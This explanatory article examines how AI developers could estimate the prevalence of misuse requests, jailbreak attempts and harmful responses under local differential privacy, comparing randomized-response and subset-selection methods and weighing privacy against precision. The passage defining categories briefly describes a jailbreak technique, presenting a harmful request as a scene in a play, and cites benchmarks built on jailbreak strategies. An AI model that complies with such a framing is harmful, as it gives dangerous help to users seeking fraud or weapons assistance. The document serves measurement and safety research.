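# Measuring how common AI misuse is with local differential privacy

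## The measurement problem and the idea of local privacy

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a way to gather statistics on sensitive matters without collecting anyone's true answer. Each participant's device randomly alters the answer before sending it, with odds that the collector knows. No single report is reliable, but the collector can correct for the odds across many reports to estimate how common each answer is. The idea goes back to survey interviews in the 1960s, and Google and Apple later used versions of it to gather usage data from browsers and phones. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude could use it to estimate how often people seek help with fraud or weapons without receiving what they typed.

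A rise in the rate of fraud requests may call for new safeguards, and a fall after a new filter goes live is some evidence that the filter works. Developers usually measure such rates by reading conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how developers sample conversations from live use and count how often the model responds badly. OpenAI, where Sheahan and Carroll work, tracks 19 categories and bases its estimates for each model on roughly 200,000 conversations or more. Outside researchers generally cannot check such figures, because developers do not share private chats. Developers themselves may have nothing to sample if the model runs on a customer's own hardware or a contract forbids them to keep prompts.

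Public chats can fill part of the gap. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a set of a million whose users agreed to publication, had newer models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies. For three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the failure rates measured this way were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. The method can't measure how common misuse is today, because it replaces only the replies, and prompts from 2023 and 2024 don't show how many people are asking about weapons now.

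### What to count

"Misuse" can refer to several different events. A misuse request is a request for harmful help, such as writing a message to trick pensioners out of their bank details. A jailbreak attempt is an input designed to get round the model's safeguards, for instance by presenting the same request as a scene in a play. A harmful response occurs only if the model complies. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced an open moderation classifier, has separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the response is harmful. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) covers jailbreaks that aim to extract personal information. It tested five models on 25,000 prompts built on 55 jailbreak strategies and checked whether each of the 125,000 replies disclosed the private detail that the prompt sought, which cannot be determined from the prompt alone.

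These rates can move independently. Better safeguards may reduce harmful responses while requests for them stay level, and a jailbreak that spreads online can increase attempts without increasing successes. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list all concern the model's replies, so a low rate under "bio risk" means that the model rarely gave harmful answers, but it doesn't show how many people asked for them.

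The developer must also choose whether to measure prevalence as the share of users or of conversations that fall in a category during a stated period. This choice of unit can change the figure severalfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example from mental health, where the concern is distress rather than misuse but the same arithmetic applies. An estimated 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, under slightly different definitions. Someone who raises such a subject once may send dozens of ordinary messages in the same week, which lowers the message share.

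Automated misuse has the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant in a week. All but one hold ten conversations each, and the last runs 5,000 to produce spam. That person makes up 0.01% of users but nearly 5% of conversations. A developer can also only count accounts or devices, not people. *Clio* (2024), an analysis of millions of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found automated spam generation that ran across multiple accounts, so one operation could look like many users.

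A harmful purpose may also become clear only over several messages, as OpenAI observed in a separate post on recognizing context in sensitive conversations. A classifier that looks at one message at a time would miss it, whichever unit the developer then counts.

### Warner's randomized response

Surveys on embarrassing subjects have long been flawed because some people refuse to answer and others answer falsely. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed getting better answers by asking for less information. The interviewee spins a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise, then says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to the group they belong to. The interviewer can't see where the spinner stopped.

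*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, describes a version with coins. A surveyor asks 1,000 people whether they took illegal drugs in the past week. Each flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A drug user therefore says "yes" 75% of the time, and anyone else 25% of the time.

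If 300 of the 1,000 are drug users, the surveyor should expect about 225 "yes" answers from them and 175 from the other 700, or 400 in all. The surveyor can estimate the true rate from that total. About 500 people answered at random, and about 250 of them said "yes" by chance. Subtracting those from the 400 leaves 150 "yes" answers among the 500 people who told the truth, which is 30%. If λ is the share of "yes" answers, the estimate is 2(λ − 0.25), here 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

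The method costs precision. The standard error, meaning the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance, is about 3.1 percentage points in this example. A direct survey in which everyone told the truth would have had one of 1.4 points. Warner showed that the variance (the standard error squared) splits into a part due to sampling and a part due to the random device. With π for the true rate and n for the number of answers, his result comes to

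π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²).

The coin version corresponds to p = 0.75, the probability that a person gives the true answer. Warner calculated that at this setting, with a true rate of one half, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. The second term does not depend on π, so the device adds just as much noise when the behaviour is rare.

However, people do not always tell the truth in direct surveys, and a larger sample does not correct the resulting bias. Warner considered a case with 1,000 respondents in which 60% belong to group A and one in ten of those deny it. The direct survey underestimates the group's share by six percentage points on average. Randomized response with p = 0.7 has 0.40 times the direct survey's mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and chance error, but with p = 0.6 it has 1.62 times as much. These comparisons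 assume that everyone cooperates fully once the spinner protects them, which Warner called an empirical question. With AI assistants, software does the randomizing, and the uncertainty is instead whether people leave the reporting switched on and run the software unaltered.

For a yes/no survey, a cleverer scheme apparently could not avoid much of the loss of precision. Duchi, Wainwright and Jordan (2013) proved in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that Warner's method is an optimal way to conduct a survey under local privacy. Questions with many possible answers leave more room for improvement. Warner suggested a separate randomized question for each class, but later methods get more information from each report. One example is subset selection, in which each device sends a random set of categories.

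### What ε allows an observer to infer

Warner's p describes one particular device. LDP states the protection in a form that applies to any randomizing procedure, through a parameter written ε (epsilon). Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let Q(S|x) be the probability that a person whose true value is x sends a report in the set S. The procedure is ε-locally differentially private if, for every S and every pair of true values x and x′,

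Q(S|x) ≤ e^ε · Q(S|x′).

No report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. In the coin survey, a drug user answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and anyone else does so with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. At ε = 0, the report is unrelated to the truth and therefore useless. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) notes that an infinite ε places no constraint on the procedure and gives no privacy.

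The definition limits what an observer can learn. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) interprets ε to mean that taking part changes the odds of a correct guess about a person by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 55 at ε = 4. Suppose an observer thinks it somewhat likely, before seeing any report, that a certain user asked for help with a weapon. One report can raise that suspicion by at most the following amounts.

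| Suspicion before the report | Highest possible after it, ε = 1 | Highest possible after it, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% |

For a yes/no question, the device sends the true answer 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 98% of the time at ε = 4. A single report at ε = 1 gives little reason to suspect someone who was not already under suspicion, but at ε = 4 it can turn a mild suspicion into a strong one. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* notes that theorists often advocate a value of ε around 1.

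The limit holds whatever the observer knew beforehand, and it does not depend on the collector's good conduct. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, point out that people can keep their data and apply the randomization themselves. But the limit applies to each report separately. By the composition rule in the same paper, two reports at ε = 1 give a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 2. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on what each report covers. If a device reports once per conversation, ε protects each conversation, and someone with twenty conversations has much weaker protection overall.

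### From a conversation to a published rate

A system for counting misuse would begin with a list of k categories, including "none", and a choice of unit and period. A classifier then reads each conversation where it is already stored, on the user's device or the business customer's server, and assigns it exactly one label. A randomizer keeps or changes the label with probabilities set by the chosen ε, and only the result is sent to the developer. The developer's server adds up the reports, corrects the totals using those probabilities, and gives each estimated rate with its standard error. The correction accounts only for the noise added by the randomizer, so any classifier errors remain in the estimates.

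Each report carries only one label, but the categories overlap. A user may attempt a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon, and OpenAI found that some users and messages showed more than one kind of risk. The developer can rank the categories and have the classifier report the most serious one that applies. Or it can use combined labels, which preserve the distinctions but lengthen the list. Ten topics, each with or without a jailbreak attempt and with or without a harmful response, make 40 labels, and "none" brings the total to 41.

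In the simplest case, each of a million devices sends one report of a yes/no label for fraud at ε = 1. A device whose true label is "yes" sends "yes" with probability 73.106%, and one whose true label is "no" does so with probability 26.894%. If 2% of the devices have a true "yes", about 14,600 of those 20,000 send "yes", as do about 263,600 of the other 980,000, so the observed share is 27.818%. The server estimates the true share as (0.27818 − 0.26894)/(0.73106 − 0.26894), or 2.0%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

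In this example, about 95% of the "yes" reports come from devices on which no fraud took place. The developer can estimate the rate fairly well but has no sound basis for acting against any one user. At ε = 4 the estimate would be more precise, but about half of the "yes" reports would be true, so a "yes" would start to look like evidence against the user who sent it.

### Where local noise protects, and the alternatives

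The gain is smaller for an ordinary cloud assistant, because the provider's servers have to process the prompt to answer it, and noise on a label hides nothing from a company that already holds the text. Local noise protects most when the model runs on the user's own device or the customer's own servers, so that the prompt never reaches the developer. It also helps when the provider handles the prompt but cannot read it, for instance inside a trusted execution environment (hardware that runs known code on data the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read), or when the provider deletes the prompt soon afterwards, as some retention policies require. After deletion, an exact label of "weapons" beside an account name would still preserve the most sensitive fact in the conversation.

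How to measure misuse thus depends heavily on whom users are willing to trust. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) sorts methods into central, local and distributed models, which differ in their assumptions about who controls the raw data. Some researchers would randomize each label before it leaves the user's device, so that users need not trust the developer with the true one. Others would add noise after protected collection, using cryptography or secure hardware to combine or mix the reports before an analyst sees them, similar to the aggregate and shuffle models in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023). Still others would keep the conversations themselves under restricted access, because a fixed list of labels cannot reveal a kind of misuse that nobody thought to include, such as the spam operation that *Clio* uncovered.

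## How locally private frequency estimates work

The fraud example had two possible labels, "yes" and "no", but a list of misuse categories has more. Researchers have designed about a dozen methods for counting these categories under LDP. Each method is a frequency oracle, which pairs a randomizer on the device with an estimator on the server that recovers how common each category is. Devices send quite different messages under different methods, but for most methods the server can decode the messages with the same formula.

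### A shared estimator

Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, showed that in most of these methods each report includes some categories and leaves out the rest. A report might name one category, list five, or carry a code that fits several. Two probabilities determine the method's accuracy. A report includes the device's true category with probability p and any particular other category with probability q.

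The server corrects for chance as it did in the yes/no example. If a share f of devices have the true label "fraud", it should expect that category in a share fp + (1 − f)q of the reports, which equals q + f(p − q). Solving for f gives the estimator:

estimated rate = (observed share − q)/(p − q).

The estimate is correct on average, whatever the true rates are. A single estimate can still fall below zero, which happens when a category with few true cases gets fewer mentions than expected by chance.

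The chance error follows from the same two probabilities. The number of mentions is a sum of independent yes/no events, so the variance of the estimate is

q(1 − q)/(n(p − q)²) + f(1 − p − q)/(n(p − q)).

For a rare category f is close to zero, and only the first term, q(1 − q)/(n(p − q)²), matters.

A good oracle has a large gap between p and q, but privacy limits that gap because p can be at most e^ε times q. The methods below handle this limit differently. Unless stated otherwise, comparisons use 20 categories (including "none"), ε = 1 and a million reports.

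### k-ary randomized response

The simplest oracle extends Warner's method from two answers to k. The device sends its true category with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other categories at random, so each of those has probability q = 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The ratio of p to q is exactly e^ε, as the definition of LDP allows. The message is the name of one category, which takes 5 bits when there are 20. The server counts how many reports name each category and applies the shared estimator.

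With 20 categories, p is 12.5% and q is 4.6%, so seven out of eight reports name a wrong category. If 2% of the devices have the label "fraud", the server should receive about 47,600 reports of fraud, compared with 46,000 if none did. The standard error of the estimated share is about 0.27 percentage points. The share of reports that are true falls as the number of categories grows. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example with 65,536 possible values, where a device sends its true value less than 0.1% of the time even at ε = 3.9.

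### Bit vectors

A device can avoid this dilution by answering a separate yes/no question about each category. It writes a row of k bits, with a 1 in the position of its true category and a 0 everywhere else. It then randomizes each bit independently, so that a 1 stays 1 with probability p and a 0 becomes 1 with probability q, and sends the row. The server counts the 1s in each position and applies the estimator to each count.

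This may seem to use up privacy k times over, but the rows for two different categories differ in only two positions. The privacy loss therefore comes from two bits, however long the row is:

e^ε = p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q).

Many pairs of p and q satisfy this equation. The basic version of RAPPOR, the system that Google built into Chrome, treats 1s and 0s symmetrically. In a single report at ε = 1, a true 1 stays a 1 with probability 0.62, and a 0 becomes a 1 with probability 0.38. The full version adds a second round of randomization, because it was meant for repeated collection, and for long lists it maps values onto a shorter row of bits. Two values can share positions in that row, so the server has to separate them by regression.

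Wang and colleagues found that symmetry wastes accuracy. A row has a single 1 and many 0s, so most of the noise in a category's count comes from 0s that turned into 1s. Their optimized unary encoding spends the whole privacy allowance on keeping 0s intact. It sets p = 1/2 and q = 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 27% at ε = 1. The true category's bit becomes a coin flip, and the variance for a rare category is

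4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

Multiplying the variance by n makes the methods easy to compare. At ε = 1, the result is 3.92 for basic RAPPOR, 3.68 for the optimized version, and 7.0 for k-ary randomized response with 20 categories. At ε = 4, it is 0.18 for basic RAPPOR and 0.08 for the optimized version, so the optimized version needs fewer than half as many reports for the same precision. Wang and colleagues also analyzed a more obvious approach, in which the device adds a random decimal number to each entry of the row and the server sums the results. The result for this approach is 8/ε², or 8.0 at ε = 1, which is worse than the other three methods.

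### Local hashing

A bit vector gets longer as categories are added to the list. Local hashing keeps the message short by sorting the categories into a few groups. The device randomly picks a hash function, a rule that assigns each category to one of g groups in a scrambled way. It applies randomized response to the group number of its true category, then sends the result with an identifier for the hash function. The server counts the report toward every category that the function assigns to the reported group.

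Here p is e^ε/(e^ε + g − 1). Any other category falls into the reported group with probability 1/g, so q = 1/g. Because each device draws its own function, two categories that share a group on one device usually fall into different groups on another, so the errors from shared groups average out across devices.

Using more groups preserves more detail about the category but makes the randomized response on the group number less reliable. The one-bit method in *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (2015) in effect hashes into two groups. A group number therefore narrows the category only to half the list, and this loss of detail remains even when privacy is very weak. The variance times n is 4.68 at ε = 1 and still 1.08 at ε = 4. Wang and colleagues showed that the best number of groups is g = e^ε + 1, which gives p = 1/2 and q = 1/(e^ε + 1). Optimized unary encoding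 uses the same values, so the two methods have the same error. At ε = 1, the best whole number of groups is four.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this common error might be the lowest possible for long lists, but they left the question open.

### Subset selection

With optimized unary encoding, a report at k = 20 contains between five and six 1s on average, but the number varies randomly between reports, which adds noise. Subset selection removes this variation by having every device send a set of exactly ω categories. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) first described the method, and Ye and Barg (2017) arrived at it independently in *Optimal Schemes for Discrete Distribution Estimation under Locally Differential Privacy*.

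The device first decides whether to include its true category, which it does with probability

p = ωe^ε/(ωe^ε + k − ω).

If the true category is in, the device draws ω − 1 others at random to complete the set. If it is out, the device draws all ω from the others. Every set that contains the true category is then e^ε times as likely as every set that does not. Another category can enter the set in either case, so

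q = p(ω − 1)/(k − 1) + (1 − p)ω/(k − 1).

The server counts how many sets contain each category and applies the shared estimator. Ye and Barg showed that the best set size is one of the two whole numbers nearest to k/(e^ε + 1). With 20 categories and ε = 1, that ratio is 5.4, and the best size is 5.

At ω = 5, p is about 0.475 and q about 0.238. A device with the label "fraud" might send {fraud, malware, none, self-harm, spam}, but it is slightly more likely to send a set of five without fraud. Suppose a million devices report and 20,000 of them (2%) have the true label "fraud". About 9,500 of these include fraud in their sets, and so do about 233,400 of the other 980,000. The server receives about 242,900 sets that include fraud, compared with the 238,100 it would expect if no device had that label.

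The 2% rate thus adds about 4,700 mentions, about eleven times the standard deviation of 430 or so that arises by chance. Dividing both figures by n(p − q), which is about 237,000, gives a rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.65% to 2.35%. The same reports give an estimate for each of the other 19 categories, with nearly the same error for the rare ones.

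A direct count of a million true labels would not have this error, because it would give the exact number of those devices that had the label. K-ary randomized response would need about 2.2 million reports to match the precision of subset selection.

### The lowest possible error

For years no known method had lower squared error than subset selection, but nobody had proved it optimal. *Optimal Compression of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2021) credited it only with "the best known constants". Ye and Barg's original lower bound allowed an error as small as 1/512 of the one they achieved. Their follow-up, *Optimal locally private estimation under ℓp loss for 1 ≤ p ≤ 2* (2018), closed the gap for very large samples drawn from a fixed distribution, but left open the case of a finite set of users.

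Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, gave the exact limit for any number of reports. Add up the expected squared errors of all k estimates, and take the least favorable set of true rates. For k ≥ e^ε + 1, the total cannot be lower than

(k − 1)(4ke^ε − (e^ε + 1)²)/(nk(e^ε − 1)²).

The proof narrows down what an optimal method can look like:

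1. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath had shown in 2014 that an optimal method needs only messages with two possible probabilities, one of them e^ε times the other. The categories under which a message has the higher probability are the ones it includes.
2. Each device can relabel the categories in a random order and send that order with its report. This treats all categories alike and does not raise the worst-case error.
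3. Fisher information, a measure of how much data can reveal about an unknown quantity, then limits how precise an estimate from such messages can be. The relabeled method reaches that limit.
4. Among these methods, the error is smallest when every message includes the same number of categories.
5. Calculus gives the best number, which is k/(e^ε + 1).

Subset selection meets all these conditions, so it attains the bound exactly when k/(e^ε + 1) is a whole number. Otherwise the set size has to be rounded, which raises the error slightly. For 20 categories at ε = 1, rounding from 5.4 to 5 raises the total squared error by about 0.25%. Pan also ran simulations, one with 100 categories and one with about 26,000 items from the click records of a Hungarian news site, and the measured errors matched the formula.

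The bound also resolves the question Wang and colleagues left open. As the list grows, the limit per category approaches 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²), which is the error of optimized unary encoding and local hashing, so these methods are as good as any for very long lists. For 20 categories at ε = 1, the total squared error of optimized unary encoding is about 14% above the limit, so its standard errors are about 7% larger than they need to be.

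For short lists or weak privacy the answer is different. When k is at most e^ε + 1, the formula for the best set size gives one or less, but a set must contain at least one category. A set of one category is just k-ary randomized response, which is therefore optimal in this range, and the lower limit becomes

(k − 1)(k + 2e^ε − 2)/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

At ε = 1 this covers lists of up to three categories, and at ε = 4 lists of up to 55. A developer with 20 categories should therefore use subset selection at ε = 1 and k-ary randomized response at ε = 4. Wang and colleagues recommended k-ary randomized response for up to 3e^ε + 2 categories, but they compared it only with unary encoding and local hashing. Between the two thresholds, k-ary randomized response outperforms both of those methods, but subset selection outperforms all three.

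Pan's proof covers unbiased estimators, which are correct on average. A server could instead use a biased estimator, for instance by replacing negative estimates with zero. This would reduce the squared error for a category that never occurs, but it would also make the estimates for rare categories too high on average. That makes it a poor choice for a developer who wants to know whether a rare kind of misuse exists.

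### What one report gives away

Two oracles with the same ε can differ in how often an observer correctly guesses a person's category from one report. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Epsilon* that ε limits only the worst case. They calculated an average, the single-report reconstruction rate, which is the share of correct guesses by an observer who knows the method, sees one report and initially considers all categories equally likely.

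With 20 categories, a blind guess at the true category is right 5% of the time. At ε = 1, an observer who sees a report from k-ary randomized response can guess the category it names and be right 12.5% of the time. With subset selection, the observer is right 9.5% of the time, because the reported set includes the true category nearly half the time but the observer still has to choose among five. Subset selection also gives the better estimate, so at ε = 1 it is preferable to k-ary randomized response on both counts.

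At ε = 4, minimizing error conflicts with making the true category hard to guess. K-ary randomized response has the lowest possible error, but an observer guesses correctly 74% of the time. Optimized unary encoding lowers this to 44% because it drops the true category half the time at any ε, but its variance for a rare category is three times as high. Gonze and colleagues found that as ε grows, the rate of correct guesses levels off at about one half for optimized unary encoding and optimized local hashing, but approaches 100% for subset selection and k-ary randomized response.

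They also corrected the earlier local hashing formula, which fails on short lists. With two categories and four groups at ε = 1, the old formula gives a success rate of 48%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The corrected rate is 61%.

These rates are useful for comparing methods but are a poor measure of the danger to an actual user, because misuse categories are not equally likely. Suppose 90% of devices have the label "none" and 2% have "fraud", so "none" is 45 times as likely. One report at ε = 1 can change those odds by a factor of at most 2.7, so the observer's best guess is still "none" whatever the report contains. At ε = 4 the maximum factor is 55, which is enough to make "fraud" the better guess.

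### Shorter messages

A subset selection report identifies one set among all possible sets of ω categories. With 20 categories and sets of five, there are 15,504 possible sets, so a report takes 14 bits. With a very detailed list of 314 categories, the best sets at ε = 1 have 84 members, and a report takes about 260 bits. All reports should use the same encoding whatever the true category is. Otherwise, the length of a message could reveal that category.

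Most of those sets are unnecessary. Pan proved that an optimal method needs at most k(k − 1)/2 + 1 different messages. The estimator works as long as every pair of categories appears together with the right total probability. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and, by a standard theorem on convex combinations, one more message than the number of pairs is enough. A report then takes about 8 bits for 20 categories and 16 bits for 314. Pan's weighted subset selection finds suitable sets by drawing candidates at random and solving for their probabilities. The computation grows with the sixth power of k, but the developer needs to run it only once for each list length and ε, and devices can download the result. Weighted subset selection has the same error and reconstruction rate as ordinary subset selection.

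Three other methods aim at short messages without that preparation.

Projective geometry response, from *Private Frequency Estimation via Projective Geometry* (2022), uses a geometric structure to give each category a preferred set of messages. As *Locally Private Histograms in All Privacy Regimes* (2024) explains, all preferred sets are the same size, and any two share the same number of messages. The device picks one message at random, and each message in its category's preferred set is e^ε times as likely to be picked as each message outside it. The structure exists only for certain sizes, which depend on a prime power (such as 3, 4, 5 or 7) chosen close to e^ε + 1.

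At ε = 1 the nearest prime power is 4, and one of the structures it allows has 21 messages. Each category has five preferred messages, and any two categories share exactly one. A list of 20 categories fits with one place to spare. A report takes 5 bits, as few as k-ary randomized response, and the standard error for a rare category is 0.18 points, the same as with subset selection. An observer guesses correctly about 9.6% of the time. Arcolezi (2026) found in *Private Frequency Estimation Via Residue Number Systems* that when the list falls well short of an available size, the reconstruction rate for this kind of structure rises sharply at larger ε, because some messages fit very few real categories.

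Decoding time is the main drawback of this method on long lists. The server works through the geometry step by step, and the time grows roughly with n + ke^ε log k. In Arcolezi's tests on a desktop computer, with 10,000 reports and 22,000 categories, decoding took between 2 and 57 seconds, depending on ε.

Optimized count-mean sketch is a form of local hashing. Apple introduced the original count-mean sketch, *Improving Count-Mean Sketch as the Leading Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimator* (2024) refined it, and Pan's 2026 paper modified it further. The device rounds the length of the list up to a prime number, draws two random numbers a and b, and computes a group for its category x as

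((ax + b) mod prime) mod B,

where B is the whole number nearest to e^ε + 1. It then randomizes the group number and sends it with a and b. For 20 categories at ε = 1, the prime is 23 and B is 4. There are 506 possible pairs of a and b, so 2,024 possible messages, and a report takes 11 bits. For 314 categories it takes 19.

These functions spread the categories almost evenly, with five or six in each group when the prime is 23. Two categories therefore share a group less often than they would if each were assigned independently, which makes the method more accurate than ordinary local hashing. By Pan's formula, its total squared error for 20 categories is at most 3.7% above the limit. For 100 categories the excess is 0.09%. The reconstruction rate at 20 categories is 9.5%. Decoding is quick for 20 categories because the server can tally the 2,024 possible messages once and then, for each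 category, add up the tallies of the 506 messages that include it.

TikTok's *Using Local Differential Privacy Frequency Estimation for Secure Data Collection* describes a method that combines hashing with subset selection. The device hashes its value, for example a web address, and sends a random set of hash values that is more likely to include the true one than any other. The server can adjust the number of possible hash values and the size of the set to balance bandwidth against error.

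Modular subset selection, Arcolezi's own method, replaces a long list of categories with shorter lists of remainders. Suppose the categories are numbered from 0 to 19 and the divisors are 11 and 13. Category 15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 2 when divided by 13, and no other category leaves the same pair. The device picks one divisor at random, computes the remainder, and applies subset selection to that remainder alone, using the full ε. It sends the server the resulting set and the divisor. The server estimates how common each remainder is, then uses weighted least squares to find the category rates that best fit all of these estimates.

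Arcolezi designed this method for long lists and tested its accuracy with 1,024 and 22,000 categories. Messages were up to half as long as those of subset selection, and the squared error was at most about 1.3 times as large. The proven guarantee is much weaker, since it allows the worst-case error to grow by a factor that the search for divisors is meant to keep below 10. Decoding took 0.13 to 0.28 seconds, compared with up to 57 seconds for projective geometry response in the same test. On lists of 100 and 1,024 categories, the method also had the lowest reconstruction rate of those Arcolezi compared. This advantage seems to depend on the length of the list. With 20 categories, the divisors 11 and 13, and sets of three remainders, Arcolezi's formula gives a reconstruction rate of 9.5% at ε = 1, the same as subset selection. Each message would take 9 or 10 bits.

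### Whether bandwidth matters

The table compares the methods for 20 categories at ε = 1. The standard errors are for a rare category and a million reports.

| Method | Bits per report | Standard error (percentage points) | Correct guesses from one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomized response | 5 | 0.27 | 12.5% |
| Basic RAPPOR | 20 | 0.20 | 8.2% |
| Optimized unary encoding | 20 | 0.19 | 9.3% |
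| Optimized local hashing | 2, plus the hash function | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| Subset selection | 14 | 0.18 | 9.5% |
| Weighted subset selection | 8 | 0.18 | 9.5% |
| Projective geometry response | 5 | 0.18 | 9.6% |
| Optimized count-mean sketch | 11 | 0.18 | 9.5% |

The messages differ fourfold in length, but all are tiny. A million reports from subset selection come to less than 2 megabytes. With 314 categories, each report takes about 33 bytes, and a million take about 32 megabytes. The addressing information on an ordinary internet packet takes about 40 bytes, so cutting a report from 260 bits to 16 would save less data than the addressing uses. *When Focus Enhances Utility* (2024), the paper behind TikTok's method, notes that encryption can lengthen the message further.

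To decode the reports, the server adds one to a counter for each category in each set. A million reports require 5 million additions with 20 categories and 84 million with 314, which a single computer can do in seconds.

Saving bandwidth therefore does not justify a larger error or a more complicated method for a misuse taxonomy. Ordinary subset selection is a sensible default when k is larger than e^ε + 1, and k-ary randomized response is a sensible default otherwise. Gonze and colleagues report that Google has integrated subset selection into its Gboard keyboard.

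Bandwidth would start to matter if a developer wanted to count something with far more possible values than a set of categories, such as which of 22,000 known jailbreak prompts people are pasting in. At ε = 1, each report would then take about 2.3 kilobytes with subset selection and 31 bits with optimized count-mean sketch.

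## The case for adding noise on the user's device

Local noise makes estimates much less precise. With 20 categories and ε = 1, a million subset selection reports estimate a 2% fraud rate about as precisely as a random sample of 6,000 true labels would. Supporters of local noise accept this loss of precision so that the developer never holds a true label.

### Breaches, court orders and changes of policy

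In *RAPPOR*, Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) argued for adding noise on the user's device, using Google's Chrome browser as their example. Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage or search engine without the user's consent, and Google wanted to know how common this was. But those settings can identify or incriminate someone. Companies usually collect such data and then protect it, for instance by removing identifiers, restricting access and deleting old records. Erlingsson and colleagues argued that these measures offer little provable protection, so they randomized the data before collection. Apple later chose local noise for a similar reason. Central differential privacy would have required raw data on Apple's servers, but with local noise, according to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017), "the server never sees or receives raw data".

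Adding noise on the user's device limits what a thief can learn from a breach. Suppose 1,000 of a million users have the true label "weapons", and a thief steals the developer's records along with the account names. If the records are exact labels, the thief has a list of those 1,000 people. If they are subset selection reports with 20 categories at ε = 1, about 238,000 of them include "weapons", and only about 475 of those come from users whose true label is "weapons".

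A curious employee learns no more than the thief. Erlingsson and colleagues also considered an insider who can see every report a browser ever sends. In RAPPOR, each browser stores one noisy version of its answer and bases all later reports on it, so there is a fixed limit on what even this insider can learn as long as the true answer stays the same.

Adding noise on the device also limits what a court order can reveal. A court can make a company hand over only the data it has, and a noisy report is weak evidence about its sender. In the example above, a report that includes "weapons" raises the chance that its sender has that label from 0.1% to 0.2%.

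A company can also change its policy on data it collects. In April 2025, in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple wrote that it did not use people's private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features. Since September 2026, its iOS 27 software has asked users whether they will share audio and text for that purpose. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reports that Apple collects the same types of data as before from people who agree, and that only the use is new. The earlier terms, in Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, allowed the company to store all of a participant's interactions with Siri, including recordings and transcripts. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a press report that "review personnel"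 may examine the shared data. Users can decline, but the episode shows how easily a company can find a new use for records it can read. If the user's device adds noise to a label before reporting it, the company cannot recover the true label from that report by changing its policy.

However, noise protects only reports already sent. A court or new management could make the company change its software so that future reports reveal more. Erlingsson and colleagues concede that an operator can easily learn more than the stated ε allows, for example by asking the same people to take part several times. People with several devices or accounts may take part more than once without realizing it. Users therefore still have to trust the operator to some extent, and the RAPPOR team recommended combining local noise with limited data retention.

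### Checking the software

Outsiders can at least check what the software on their own devices does. Chromium (2014), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, published the code that sent RAPPOR reports. A public Chromium settings file gave the noise level and message size for each type of measurement. Anyone could see, for instance, that measurements with fewer than 500,000 reports a day had a separate noise setting, which engineers needed explicit approval to use.

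Apple's software is mostly closed, but *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2023) explains that the company built its early protections into the operating system so that researchers could verify its claims by reverse-engineering the code. Outside researchers did this with macOS in 2017 and worked out Apple's daily privacy budget. Users can also check their phone's settings to see the noisy reports that left the device, but they cannot tell from a single report whether the device used the promised odds.

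Promises about a server are harder to check. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple says that the system never stores user data and that outsiders can verify this. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside analysis, found that the system's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with storing nothing. But Apple had released only part of the source code. Researchers have also found attacks on trusted execution environments, the hardware that many such systems rely on. If the device randomizes a label before sending it, a flaw in the server or its hardware would not expose the true label.

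Inspection has limits too. Someone has to repeat it after every update, and the guarantee covers only the label, so a report may still reveal its sender's internet address. *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (2025) therefore combines local noise with Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that hides the sender's address from the receiving server by passing messages through a relay.

### Deployments at Google, Apple and Microsoft

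Three large companies have shown that local noise is practical on ordinary consumer devices.

| Deployment | What devices reported | Scale | ε | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
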